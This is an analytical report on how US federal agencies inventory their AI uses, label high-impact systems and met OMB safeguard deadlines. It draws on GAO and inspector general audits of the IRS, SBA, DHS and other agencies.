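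They also said they might have left some tools out because listing them would have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested describing such tools in general terms in the main inventory and keeping a separate, more detailed list for investigators.

AI is harder to identify in contracts, which typically specify the result the agency wants, not the technology that will produce it. About 80% of the uses in the June 2025 inventory involved a contractor or a commercial product. The IRS had not reviewed its existing contracts for AI, and a procurement official said that thousands of documents remained unexamined. Procurement officials worried that keyword searches would miss contracts that never use the term "AI," although a colleague who had tried such searches considered them feasible. The IRS already had commercial software for searching the full text of contracts.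 GAO knew about the software, which has AI features, because the IRS had listed it in its AI inventory.

Staff losses made it harder to keep the inventory accurate. Between January and May 2025, the research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, about 10% of its staff. The team that maintains the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its employees and contractors. It stopped its quality reviews and began accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials told GAO they would rather have a partial entry than none.

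That is a reasonable choice for a depleted team, and it probably explains many of the blank fields. It doesn't explain the older omissions, because the 43 late uses predate the cuts by more than two years and the lack of any mention of contractors in the instructions was a drafting problem.

SBA officials said that in the early years they had asked about AI only within the office of the chief information officer, so they missed the fraud tool. In 2024 they introduced a form to collect uses from the whole agency. But they could not explain why SBA did not publish the resulting list, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left. The post of chief information officer also changed hands several times early in the second Trump administration, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

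For the 2022 inventories, agencies had given simpler reasons. The US Agency for International Development said it had included research projects by mistake. The State Department had included its research projects because it expected them to be used. NASA told GAO that it depended on its AI practitioners "to report faithfully on their activities," and that some information might not be available.

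The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, four of which concerned its AI inventory. In February 2026, while GAO's draft report was out for comment, the IRS published a policy that explains when AI from outside suppliers counts and how to handle sensitive uses. SBA accepted one recommendation, to establish procedures for reporting its AI and to document its decisions. GAO lists that recommendation as open. A bill in Congress would require SBA to carry it out and to send Congress a plan within 45 days of enactment.

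### Why yearly totals do not measure adoption

OMB counted 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported a 105% increase from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the increase at nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. The growth estimate therefore depends heavily on the 2024 figure used, and neither percentage measures how much the government's use of AI grew.

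Counting AI uses is difficult partly because the definition of AI has shifted. For 2023, agencies had to list every regression model, however simple. Regression is a basic statistical method for predicting one quantity from others, and many agencies have used it for decades. IRS officials told GAO that the 2024 instructions dropped this requirement. But the instructions also expanded the inventories by using the definition of AI in a 2018 defense law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025). An agency's total could therefore rise or fall between 2023 and 2024 without any change in its software.

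The totals also depend on what agencies exclude. FedScoop attributed part of the 2025 increase to NASA disclosing more of its research uses. The 1,241 uses in the 2023 review came from only 20 agencies and included 353 that were not public, so the difference between that count and the 2025 total is not a meaningful measure of growth.

Agencies also count AI uses in different units, partly because OMB allowed collective reporting of common commercial uses in 2025. The Department of Justice combines entries when several of its components use the same commercial tool for the same single purpose. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only commercial products, such as Microsoft's Copilot for drafting documents, with a range of 1 to 100 licenses or users for each purpose. If the IRS followed its auditors' advice on the shared audit model, it would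 have three entries instead of one.

Agencies also report more AI uses when they search better. The IRS had started 42 of its 126 active uses before June 2022, but its first list that August had only ten entries. Roughly 30 of the uses added later were therefore old AI that the IRS had left off its first list.

Finally, counting entries gives a project that has barely begun the same weight as a service used by millions. IRS voice bots and chatbots handled over 5 million sessions in the 2024 tax filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025, but they accounted for 13 entries in the June 2025 inventory.

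## Do agencies recognize which of their AI uses are high-risk?

Agencies have been fairly consistent from year to year about which AI uses they call high-risk, but the public record rarely shows whether the labels are right. The safeguards and the risk questions on OMB's inventory form apply only to uses that the agency has labeled high-impact. An agency must write a justification if it labels a use "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact," but it doesn't have to explain a label of "not high-impact," and nobody outside the agency has to approve either choice. An agency that underestimates a use's risk therefore also publishes less of the information that could reveal the mistake.

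### How labels changed between 2024 and 2025

Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, tracked individual AI uses through three yearly releases of the government-wide inventory. Each release replaces the one before it. The inventory had 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025.

Tracking a use across the files is hard because the 2024 file has no identifiers and the other two files use different formats. The researchers first matched entries within each agency by title, which linked 1,162 uses between 2024 and 2025. A program then scored the remaining pairs, giving 72% of the weight to the title, 20% to the description and 8% to the bureau, and proposed the best one-to-one matches. One of the researchers reviewed 186 proposals by hand and accepted 170. The reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" as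 a match for "Taxpayer 90," for instance, but rejected a match between "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool."

This produced 1,332 linked uses, or 62% of the 2024 entries. Agencies may have discontinued the others, merged them or renamed them beyond recognition. An agency that rethinks a tool might well change its name and risk label together, so the linked uses could understate how often labels changed.

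The 2023 inventory did not include risk labels, so the researchers could compare labels only for the later two years.

| Label in 2024 | Linked uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but not high-impact | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety-impacting | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |
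| Blank or other | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

In 2024, agencies placed 272 of the linked uses in at least one of the two high-risk categories. In 2025, they labeled 228 of these (84%) as high-impact, 16 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and 28 as not high-impact. They gave no reason for 18 of the 28, including all of those at VA.

The 84% fits what legal scholars expected from the text of the rules. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the 2024 and 2025 memoranda and concludes that they cover largely the same AI, despite the merged categories. Friedler contributed to the 2024 version while working in the Biden White House.

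Agencies may have been right to move some of the 44 uses out of the top category. Young's definition of safety-impacting AI included effects on the climate and environment, which the 2025 definition of high-impact AI does not mention. The 2025 list of presumed high-impact purposes also omits deciding who is subject to a financial audit, which was on the 2024 rights-impacting list, although an audit selection tool can still count if it meets the general definition. An agency may also have labeled a use too cautiously in 2024, or changed how it uses the tool. Das and colleagues read public entries and did not examine the systems, so we can't tell how many of the 44 lowered labels were mistakes.

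Agencies also moved some uses into higher-risk categories. They classed 13 uses as neither rights- nor safety-impacting in 2024 but as high-impact in 2025. Another 44 went from "neither" to presumed high-impact but determined not to be, while 16 came down into that category. The 2024 form had no such option, so if a chief AI officer had lifted the presumption for a use, the agency would probably have listed it as "neither." For any such use, the 2025 inventory disclosed a decision that the 2024 inventory did not show.

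The clearest signs of error are cases in which agencies gave different labels to what looks like the same AI. In 2024, the Department of Justice twice listed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, and labeled it rights-impacting both times. It listed the tool twice again in 2025, but this time the Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact and the Bureau of Prisons did not. It is hard to see why the stakes would be lower at the agency that holds the prisoners, even if the two offices use the tool differently. VA also labeled two product lines of ultrasound machines rights- and safety-impacting in 2024, then labeled only one high-impact in 2025, though it described their outputs identically that year. VA did not explain the difference.

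### What reasons agencies gave

In the 2025 inventory, agencies labeled 110 AI uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and wrote justifications for 109 of them. Das and colleagues found that only 69 of the 109 justifications were distinct texts.

The Department of Justice gave the same one-sentence justification in all 32 cases, saying that the AI's output is not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects. One case was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for searching records about people. The department described Accurint's outputs in the same words in both years but moved it out of the rights-impacting category without saying what had changed.

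Das and colleagues suggest that many agencies may have assessed broad types of AI instead of individual uses, but most of the repeated justifications come from the Justice Department. The other agencies' 77 justifications include about 68 distinct texts. The repetition is therefore strong evidence of boilerplate at Justice but much weaker evidence of it elsewhere.

Even some original justifications don't address OMB's definition of high-risk AI. Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, explained that its facial matching for airline check-in was "an option for travelers, not a requirement." Having a choice does reduce the risk to travelers, but OMB's definition depends on how the agency uses the output, not on whether people agreed to take part. In several entries, the Department of Energy wrote that the use was still in development and that its impact "has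 not been determined." That is a reason to postpone deciding whether the use is high-risk. Postponing does no harm if the department decides before the AI goes into service, but the inventory has no field for recording that it will.

Agencies may have done much more analysis than they published. According to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), the Energy Department has a working group on high-impact AI and a checklist for identifying it. The Department of Transportation has a committee that advises on possible effects on rights and safety, and a system for tracking determinations. The Labor Department keeps its impact assessment forms in an internal repository. An inventory entry would show none of this, and Justice could have done 32 separate analyses but published only its one sentence.

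These are the agencies' own descriptions of their procedures, so they don't show how carefully anyone applied those procedures to a particular tool. An auditor could find out by asking for the written determinations that Vought's memorandum requires. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general has reviewed a sample of eight uses. The public can't ask for the files in the same way and has to rely on the published summaries, which must cover "each individual determination." If Justice has published only the repeated sentence, it doesn't seem to have met that requirement.

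Agencies kept changing the risk labels on their AI uses around the April 2026 deadline for the safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that by July the department had lowered a few labels, at least one without giving a reason, and raised one.

### What makes AI "a principal basis" for a decision?

Most of these disputes are about the phrase "a principal basis" in the definition of high-impact AI. Agencies often deny that a tool's output is a principal basis for any decision with significant effects.

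Homeland Security relies heavily on this argument. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact and 46 as "presumed but not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, the department explained that the AI only supports its staff's work. Homeland Security and Justice account for roughly 70% of the government's "presumed but not high-impact" labels. Both departments do a lot of law enforcement, which OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes covers in particular detail, so we would expect them to have many uses to classify. But it also means the exceptions are concentrated where AI can contribute to an arrest or a deportation.

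One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants and rap sheets for immigration officers. The department argued that the tool produces only standardized addresses, which are not a principal basis for any significant decision. Although an address does not tell officers whom to arrest, it may determine which home they visit, and an error could send them to the wrong one. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" sets "a pretty high definitional bar."

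The requirement that an AI system's output be a principal basis for a decision dates from the Biden administration. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding document that strongly influenced the 2024 memorandum, applied to systems with "the potential to meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to services. Friedler and Selbst point out that the 2024 memorandum adopted most of the *Blueprint*'s categories but added this requirement.

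OMB explained its approach in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a response to 208 public submissions on its draft. Some commenters complained that the definitions were broad enough to catch harmless uses. Others wanted an exhaustive list of regulated uses, or tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected the exhaustive list because agencies' missions vary too much and the risk of AI depends on its context. It judged a general definition with a list of presumptions to be simpler than tiers.

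This argument is reasonable, as the example of the IRS model that moved from research to audit selection shows. But a rule that depends on context must be applied by someone who knows the context, in this case the agency that wants to use the AI.

Vought's definition refers to "a" principal basis, not "the" principal basis, so a decision can have several. Homeland Security seems to have accepted this for Hurricane Score, a tool that rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The department's 2025 entry described the score "as one of many factors" in managing a case but still labeled it high-impact. If that label was correct, an agency cannot take a tool out of the category just by showing that staff also consider other information.

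Another difficulty is that the list of presumed purposes covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Two officials could agree that a facial recognition tool is not a principal basis for any decision and still label it differently. One might treat this as a reason to lift the presumption, pick the middle label and write a justification. The other might reason that the presumption never applied, pick "not high-impact" and write nothing, leaving the public no justification to question. This may explain some of the 18 lowered labels that came without reasons.

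### A triage tool as a test case

The phrase is hardest to apply to triage tools, which determine the order in which staff review cases or how closely they review them. Das and colleagues found that agencies had labeled almost half of their triage tools high-impact.

The Social Security Administration uses an AI tool called Quick Disability Determinations to pick out disability claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, so that staff can decide them quickly. Before labeling a tool like this as high-risk or not, an official has to settle whether the decision to consider is which claims to speed up or whether to approve them.

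If the decision is whether to award benefits, the model's output is probably not a principal basis for it. An examiner can reject a claim that the model selected or approve one that it did not select, and in both cases decides mainly on the medical evidence.

If the decision is which claim to process first, the model's output is almost the entire basis for it. The official then has to judge whether being processed first significantly affects access to benefits. It could for someone with no income if the fast track saves months, but it probably would not if it saves a few days.

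The memorandum's wording supports considering the order of the queue as well as the award. Its definition of high-impact AI covers "decisions or actions" and includes effects on people's access to government services, which a long delay can restrict. Vought also writes elsewhere that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision or "silently declines to take an action," but that passage describes sources of risk and doesn't widen the definition.

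A failure to flag a case matters more for another of the agency's models, Targeted Denial Review, which picks out denied claims likely to contain an error so that staff can check them. If the model misses a wrongly denied claim, the claimant loses the chance of that extra check. Nobody has made a new decision about the claim, and the claimant has no way of knowing that a model didn't flag it.

The agency could settle much of this by measuring how often examiners depart from the model's suggestions and how long similar claims wait on and off the fast track. If examiners nearly always agree with the model, or if waiting times differ greatly, the case for the high-impact label is strong. The inventory does not require either figure.

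### What the inventory asks now

OMB has also changed the questions that agencies answer about each use. The public file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Some of the questions it dropped in 2025 would have helped outsiders check a label:

- whether the AI could take a significant action without direct human involvement (more than 60% had answered no)
- whether the AI significantly influenced decisions that could harm particular people or groups
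- what the agency had done about differences in performance between demographic groups
- whether documentation of the AI was available for review inside the agency (17% of entries had reported complete documentation and 16% had reported none)

The question about demographic groups disappeared along with the rule behind it. The removal of the question about human involvement is harder to explain, because human oversight is still one of the seven minimum practices. The 2025 form instead has a question about whether the AI has a fail-safe, which is only part of oversight. OMB also added questions about operator training and the reasons for lifting a presumption.

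Agencies answered more of the form, perhaps partly because it was shorter. Among entries that had to state whether the agency had built or bought the AI, the share that left the answer blank fell from about one in five to under 3%. Blank answers about demographic variables fell from 58% to 35%. Almost every 2025 entry named the type of AI, compared with 44% in 2023, but agencies now choose from a list of broad categories instead of naming specific methods.

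This is a real improvement, but it was very uneven across agencies. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both years, on procurement, data, personal information and authorization to operate. Justice supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and VA accounted for 84% of the answers that were given in 2024 but missing in 2025. For example, VA had reported in 2024 that its Care Assessment Needs Score, a set of models that estimate patients' health risks, used race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left that question blank, and nothing in the entry suggests that the models had changed.

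Even when agencies labeled a use high-impact, they did not always describe its potential impacts. In the version of the 2025 inventory that the researchers downloaded in April 2026, that field was blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 45% of the total. VA accounted for 94 of them. It later completed most of its risk management answers and relabeled the remaining uses so that they no longer needed any.

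The public now has the least information about the AI that federal employees use most widely. In 2024, agencies indicated in each entry whether the use was one of 19 common commercial tasks. In 2025, each agency reported only whether it used commercial AI for each of 20 tasks, without describing individual uses. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarize long documents rose from 39% to 87%, partly because an agency now has to answer only once. Of the 45 agencies in the 2025 file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but the file has no questions about what data they give it or who checks the results.

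OMB still requires agencies to list any high-impact use of these products separately, but someone has to recognize it first. One employee might use Copilot to summarize a long policy report, and another might use it to summarize a disability claimant's medical file before deciding the claim. Both could look like the same routine task. Unless the second employee or a manager realizes that the summary may be a principal basis for the decision, the agency will report both uses under a single "yes."

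## Were the required safeguards in place when the deadlines passed?

Several agencies had only some of the required safeguards in place when the April 2026 deadline passed, and others published nothing that would let the public check. By then, agencies had to apply the seven minimum practices to each AI use they had labeled high-impact, get a waiver, or stop using it. Most of the evidence comes from the agencies' own inventories and from journalists who compared those inventories with statements from agency spokespeople. An inspector general's audit provides firmer evidence about the Internal Revenue Service.

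### The first deadline, in December 2024

Young's memorandum set the first deadline, December 1, 2024. An agency that could not meet the deadline for a particular use had to ask OMB for an extension by October 15, according to Biometric Update. Agencies could also waive individual practices. The memorandum directed them to disclose their waivers publicly, but FedScoop found that public information about the waivers was still inconsistent a year and a half later.

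Seven weeks after the deadline took effect, President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it. Just Security pointed out that the memorandum remained in place, "at least for now," but the administration soon ordered OMB to revise it. During that revision, at least one agency, the IRS, wrote interim guidance that suspended the AI governance duties of its AI Assurance Team until OMB and the Treasury Department gave further instructions.

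OMB's replacement memorandum gave agencies until April 3, 2026, four months beyond the longest extension the old one allowed.

Agencies' earlier work on the safeguards makes it harder to excuse them for missing the second deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, argued that they had been working on much the same practices since March 2024, which was "a pretty decent runway." The argument is fair, since OMB kept most of the practices. It is somewhat weaker for the IRS, which had suspended part of its governance work, but even the IRS then had a full year to prepare.

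### What agencies reported in April 2026

Anex-Ries was speaking to FedScoop for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April deadline. Unlike auditors, its reporters could not demand records, and agencies were free to ignore them. The article names 15 agencies, so it doesn't provide a compliance rate for all 28. But the reporters also read the updated inventories, some of which did not match what the agencies had told them.

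NASA is the clearest example. A spokesperson said NASA had removed AI uses that did not meet the requirements and that its one remaining high-impact use had the proper guardrails. But NASA's updated inventory listed that use's monitoring protocols as still in progress and its independent review as not completed. The minimum practices require both. Unless NASA had a waiver or was running the AI as a certified pilot, the inventory entry shows that it had not complied.

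The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was more open, telling FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its AI uses and applying the necessary practices. Its updated inventory, posted after the deadline, showed that its one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. Vought's memorandum does not let an agency keep using such a system just because it is still working on the safeguards.

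The State Department's compliance is harder to judge. Its two remaining high-impact uses had met some of the requirements, but neither entry included information about an established appeal process. The memorandum requires appeals only where appropriate, so the department might have lacked a required safeguard or decided that the requirement did not apply.

VA had the most blank compliance fields to fill in. It completed nine for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include AI that helps review colonoscopy results and breast exams. It moved four other uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, which exempted them from the requirements. VA told FedScoop that it had complied.

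Das and colleagues found 94 deployed VA uses with no description of their potential impacts, which equals the 90 uses that VA completed plus the four it rolled back. The researchers probably saw the entries before VA updated them, which would explain the apparent conflict with their finding.

VA supplied 810 answers in this update. The answers alone don't show whether VA had already had the safeguards in place for months and only then reported them, or whether its staff completed the forms in a hurry.

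The Labor Department said it had implemented every required practice. "Any use case that did not meet federal standards has been paused or discontinued," a spokesperson told FedScoop. Labor's new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personally identifiable information. But its previous inventory did not give risk levels, so readers cannot tell which high-impact uses, if any, Labor stopped.

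The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, said it had not needed to end any AI use for noncompliance. Its inventory does not sort uses by risk level, so the public cannot tell which ones needed the safeguards. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses, so they had no safeguards to report.

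### The agencies that posted no update

The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services (HHS), Commerce and Transportation neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory in time for its April article. They may still have had the safeguards in place, since a department can finish an impact assessment and be slow to publish the fact. HHS had set out a plan in late 2025 to comply by April 3, according to *A Check-Up On HHS' Push To Implement AI Infrastructure* (Thompson, 2026).

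Justice and Homeland Security are more concerning because both had reported unfinished work on AI used in law enforcement. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* counted nine high-impact uses at the FBI, including facial recognition, biometric matching across large datasets and automatic vehicle identification. The FBI and other parts of the Justice Department had not completed the required impact assessments.

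At the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already using an app called Mobile Fortify in immigration operations. An agent photographs someone, and the app checks the person's identity by biometric matching against a database. But ICE was still working on the impact assessment and had yet to identify the app's potential impacts, according to the department's January 2026 inventory, FedScoop reported.

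FedScoop reported in April that the app was still in use. Its inventory entry had not changed, so the public could not tell whether ICE had finished the assessment or missed the deadline.

Homeland Security had an unusual excuse. By the time of FedScoop's article, a partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, and the 43-day shutdown of 2025 had also affected it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected this as a reason for missing a legal obligation, because "people knew this deadline was coming up." The shutdowns could explain some delay in the paperwork, but they are a poor justification for continuing to use AI without the safeguards, because an agency too short of staff to assess a tool can still stop using it.

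Homeland Security posted its updated inventory in mid-July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop reported that it reflected the risk management practices the department had implemented for high-impact uses. The update is progress, but it is weak evidence of what was in place in April.

### Four ways to comply on paper

An agency that was missing safeguards could add them, waive them, stop using the AI, or decide that the use was not high-impact after all. After any of these, the agency can report that it has no noncompliant high-impact AI, but the effects on the people subject to the AI's decisions are very different.

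| What the agency does | Example from April 2026 | What a reader can check | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the safeguard | VA's 90 deployed uses | The agency's answers to the compliance questions | Whether the documents are accurate and the safeguard works |
| Stops the use | VA's four rolled-back uses | The change of status, if an earlier version listed the use | Whether staff have really stopped using the AI |
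| Relabels the use | Two Copilot entries at the Energy Department | The change of label, by comparing versions | Whether the new label is right |
| Waives a practice | One document search tool at the Energy Department | The waiver, if the agency reports it | Whether the risk assessment supports it |

Relabeling is the easiest outcome to confirm because anyone with both versions of an inventory can see that the label changed, though finding the earlier version may take some work. But confirming the change doesn't show that it was justified.

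The Energy Department relabeled its two deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. This may well have been a correction, since the laboratory may have been too cautious when it first labeled these general-purpose tools high-impact. EPA made the same change to an AI-powered records management system. The timing of these changes is suspicious, but the deadline may also have prompted officials to look closely at old labels for the first time.

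People no longer face the risk from a system once an agency has really stopped using it. VA's rollbacks to "pre-deployment" could mean that staff withdrew a working tool until they had tested it properly, or that the tool had never been in full use and the earlier entry was wrong. Labor's "paused or discontinued" leaves open whether some uses will return. The State Department retired a high-impact use that it had listed as a pilot, while its spokesperson said the department had decommissioned none of its AI. Both can be true if the pilot simply ended.

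The rules exist to make agencies apply safeguards, but that is the outcome outsiders are least able to verify. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* criticizes inventory descriptions for being "typically just a sentence, and rarely more than a paragraph." A reader who can't tell how an agency uses a system will struggle to judge whether its testing or human oversight is adequate. An inventory is better evidence when it reports that the agency fell short. NASA had no obvious reason to understate its compliance, so its admission that monitoring was unfinished deserves more trust than a spokesperson's general assurance.

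### Why waivers are rare

Agencies have hardly used waivers, at least in public. Of the 20 compliance plans that FedScoop reviewed in 2025, 17 addressed waivers, though the Securities and Exchange Commission said only that it planned to develop a process. No agency said it had approved one. Labor, VA, the Export-Import Bank and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency said they had found no AI use that needed a waiver.

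In April 2026, FedScoop found that the Energy Department was using a waiver for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned from past work. In its entry for the tool, the department says that its chief AI officer waived the independent review and reported this to OMB. But the same entry labels the tool as not high-impact, and tools with that label do not need an independent review. Either the waiver was unnecessary, the label was wrong, or the department changed the label and left the old answers in place.

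The small number of waivers does not show that agencies are meeting every requirement, because an agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a use is not high-impact. That decision takes less work than a waiver and lifts all seven required practices, while a waiver lifts only the ones it names. Officials who doubt that they can meet a requirement therefore have an incentive to question whether the use is high-impact before they seek a waiver.

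Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach, and told FedScoop that waivers could indicate "how risk management implementation is really going." A moderate rise could be a good sign if it meant that agencies were keeping the high-impact label on difficult cases and explaining which safeguards they could not apply.

### What an inspector general found at the IRS

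The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, went beyond the public entries. It issued its audit, "Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices," on September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the IRS was using AI for hundreds of purposes and in some cases had not yet assessed the risks.

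TIGTA recommended that the IRS follow OMB's risk management requirements for high-impact AI, and the IRS agreed. According to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026), the agency said it would complete impact assessments for "currently deployed high-impact AI use cases as of November 2026." So nearly six months after the deadline, the IRS was still using high-impact AI without finished assessments. Unless waivers or the pilot exemption covered those uses, it should have stopped them in April.

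The public had little warning of this. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* identified one high-impact use among at least 16 IT-related IRS uses in Treasury's January 2026 inventory. It was an AI agent, not yet deployed, for finding security and compliance problems in the code that sets up cloud systems. By September, the IRS had either deployed that tool or was using other high-impact AI. GAO had found the agency's internal inventory incomplete in March, so the IRS may also have had uses that it did not know it needed to assess.

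TIGTA also examined how the IRS checked the data behind its AI, which an impact assessment has to cover. Program managers and data scientists told the auditors they had been checking data quality. But when TIGTA reviewed the documentation for five uses, it found that one had documents describing numerous testing procedures and four had no testing documentation.

Five uses are too few to estimate how common missing documents are across the IRS. For the four without documents, the evidence that staff did the checks comes from interviews with the people responsible. Without records, an independent reviewer has little to examine, and new staff can't repeat the checks when the data changes.

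TIGTA identified a cause for this problem, which GAO did not do for its finding about VA's inventory. Managers in the Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics unit, which also produces the IRS's AI inventory, acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk. TIGTA concluded that they "did not prioritize" documenting or standardizing the checks. The unit's staff losses in early 2025 may help explain why.

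TIGTA warned that the lack of written procedures could lead to inaccurate, biased or unreliable outputs and significant financial losses. Bracken's account describes no case in which a faulty model harmed a taxpayer. In an earlier evaluation of the IRS's AI, TIGTA (2025) had also said that AI could amplify existing biases and that the agency had to be diligent in protecting taxpayers' rights.

The IRS told TIGTA that it had already adopted standard procedures for checking data and documenting whether it was suitable. Its current AI governance policy is also fairly strict. It calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses. If an official determines that a presumed high-impact use does not qualify, the policy calls for a review that can override that decision, which OMB's memorandum does not explicitly require. The audit shows that the agency's practice fell far short of this policy.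 In September 2026, the IRS was still promising the impact assessments that the independent reviewers would need.

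## Do AI officers, boards and plans lead to working controls?

Most large agencies have appointed a chief AI officer and published a compliance plan, but these steps have not reliably led to working controls. The clearest evidence comes from the Department of Agriculture (USDA), which had an officer, a strategy and a compliance plan but had started 73 of its 82 operational AI uses without the security approval that its own rules required.

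### How many agencies have officers and plans

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University made the broadest count of the officers and plans that Young's 2024 memorandum required. For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), they looked for both at 266 federal agencies, using information that was public by October 20, 2024. They also interviewed some chief AI officers anonymously.

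Large agencies had mostly done what OMB asked. Of the 24 Chief Financial Officers Act agencies and 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees, 33 had publicly named an AI officer, and 30 had published either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. Across all 266 agencies, only 80 had named an officer on an official website, though others may have appointed one without announcing it.

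A 2019 executive order required 40 agencies to publish AI plans, and a 2022 assessment found that only five had. Wang and colleagues compare that 12% with the 86% of large agencies that met the 2024 requirement, and call the improvement significant. Some improvement is likely, but the two figures measure different things. The earlier plans covered how agencies would regulate other people's AI, and GAO found in 2023 that some agencies did not know whether they had to write one. The 86% also leaves out small agencies, which had the worst record in 2024.

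Of the publicly named AI officers, 89% already held another senior post, such as chief information officer or chief data officer, and the researchers doubt that all of them can give AI governance enough attention. But a chief information officer already has authority over the agency's computer systems, which a newcomer would have to build up.

Despite their new duties, about 65% of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budget documents. The others sought an average of $270,000 for the AI officer's staff and operations, excluding the Defense Department, which proposed $435 million for its AI office.

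### What the plans say

Wang and colleagues also checked what was in the 42 compliance plans they found.

| What the plan reported | Plans | Share of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| An internal AI governance body | 37 | 88% |
| Barriers to responsible use of AI | 28 | 67% |
| Work on internal guidance for generative AI | 25 | 60% |
| Safeguards and oversight for generative AI | 14 | 33% |
| How those safeguards operate | 9 | 21% |

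Far more agencies could report a governance body than could explain how a safeguard would work. The last row counts only nine agencies, but others may have had working safeguards that they did not describe in their plans.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, examined the substance of the plans and judged them more harshly. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) looked for plans from 50 agencies, found 31 and identified five themes in them. The only favorable theme was that many agencies had adopted the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework.

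The most common problem was that agencies repeated OMB's requirements in their plans without saying how they would meet them. The Energy Department wrote that a working group would "facilitate the implementation of minimum risk management practices," but gave no criteria for deciding which uses needed them. When OMB asked agencies to describe barriers to responsible AI use, the Securities and Exchange Commission answered that it planned to set up a group to identify them.

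Other plans were hard to follow or incomplete. Homeland Security's 13-page plan referred readers to four other documents totaling 41 pages. The talent section of the Transportation Department's plan covered hiring people to develop and deploy AI but not to evaluate it.

EPIC was not a neutral reader, since it had urged OMB to require more disclosure. Tobin-Miyaji's criticism that the plans rarely discuss specific AI uses also seems unfair, because OMB has agencies report those uses in their inventories. Vague plans also don't reliably predict what agencies do next. By 2025, the Energy Department had its working group and a checklist, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose plan had been just as vague, was still only planning a waiver process.

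### Homeland Security had a strategy but no plan to carry it out

An inspector general can check whether the arrangements in an agency's plan have any effect. Homeland Security's inspector general released an audit of the department's AI governance on January 30, 2025. The audit examined how far the department had developed and implemented policies for its growing use of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*.

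The Department of Homeland Security had a chief AI officer, an AI task force, several working groups, AI-specific guidance, and a strategy dating from 2020. But more than four years later, the department had not met some of the strategy's goals or developed an implementation plan, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

The department collected and published information about its AI. But the auditors also found that neither the department nor its component agencies had a formal process to check the accuracy of the AI data they reported, according to Seldon's *OIG*, a summary of the audit.

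Its privacy safeguards had a similar weakness. The department's Privacy Office conducts Privacy Compliance Reviews, which check whether a technology follows privacy law and policy. Nextgov reported that it was unclear whether AI that could affect privacy or rights had to go through one. The auditors also found that the office had insufficient controls over the reviews it had required or recommended, which made it more likely that some would never happen.

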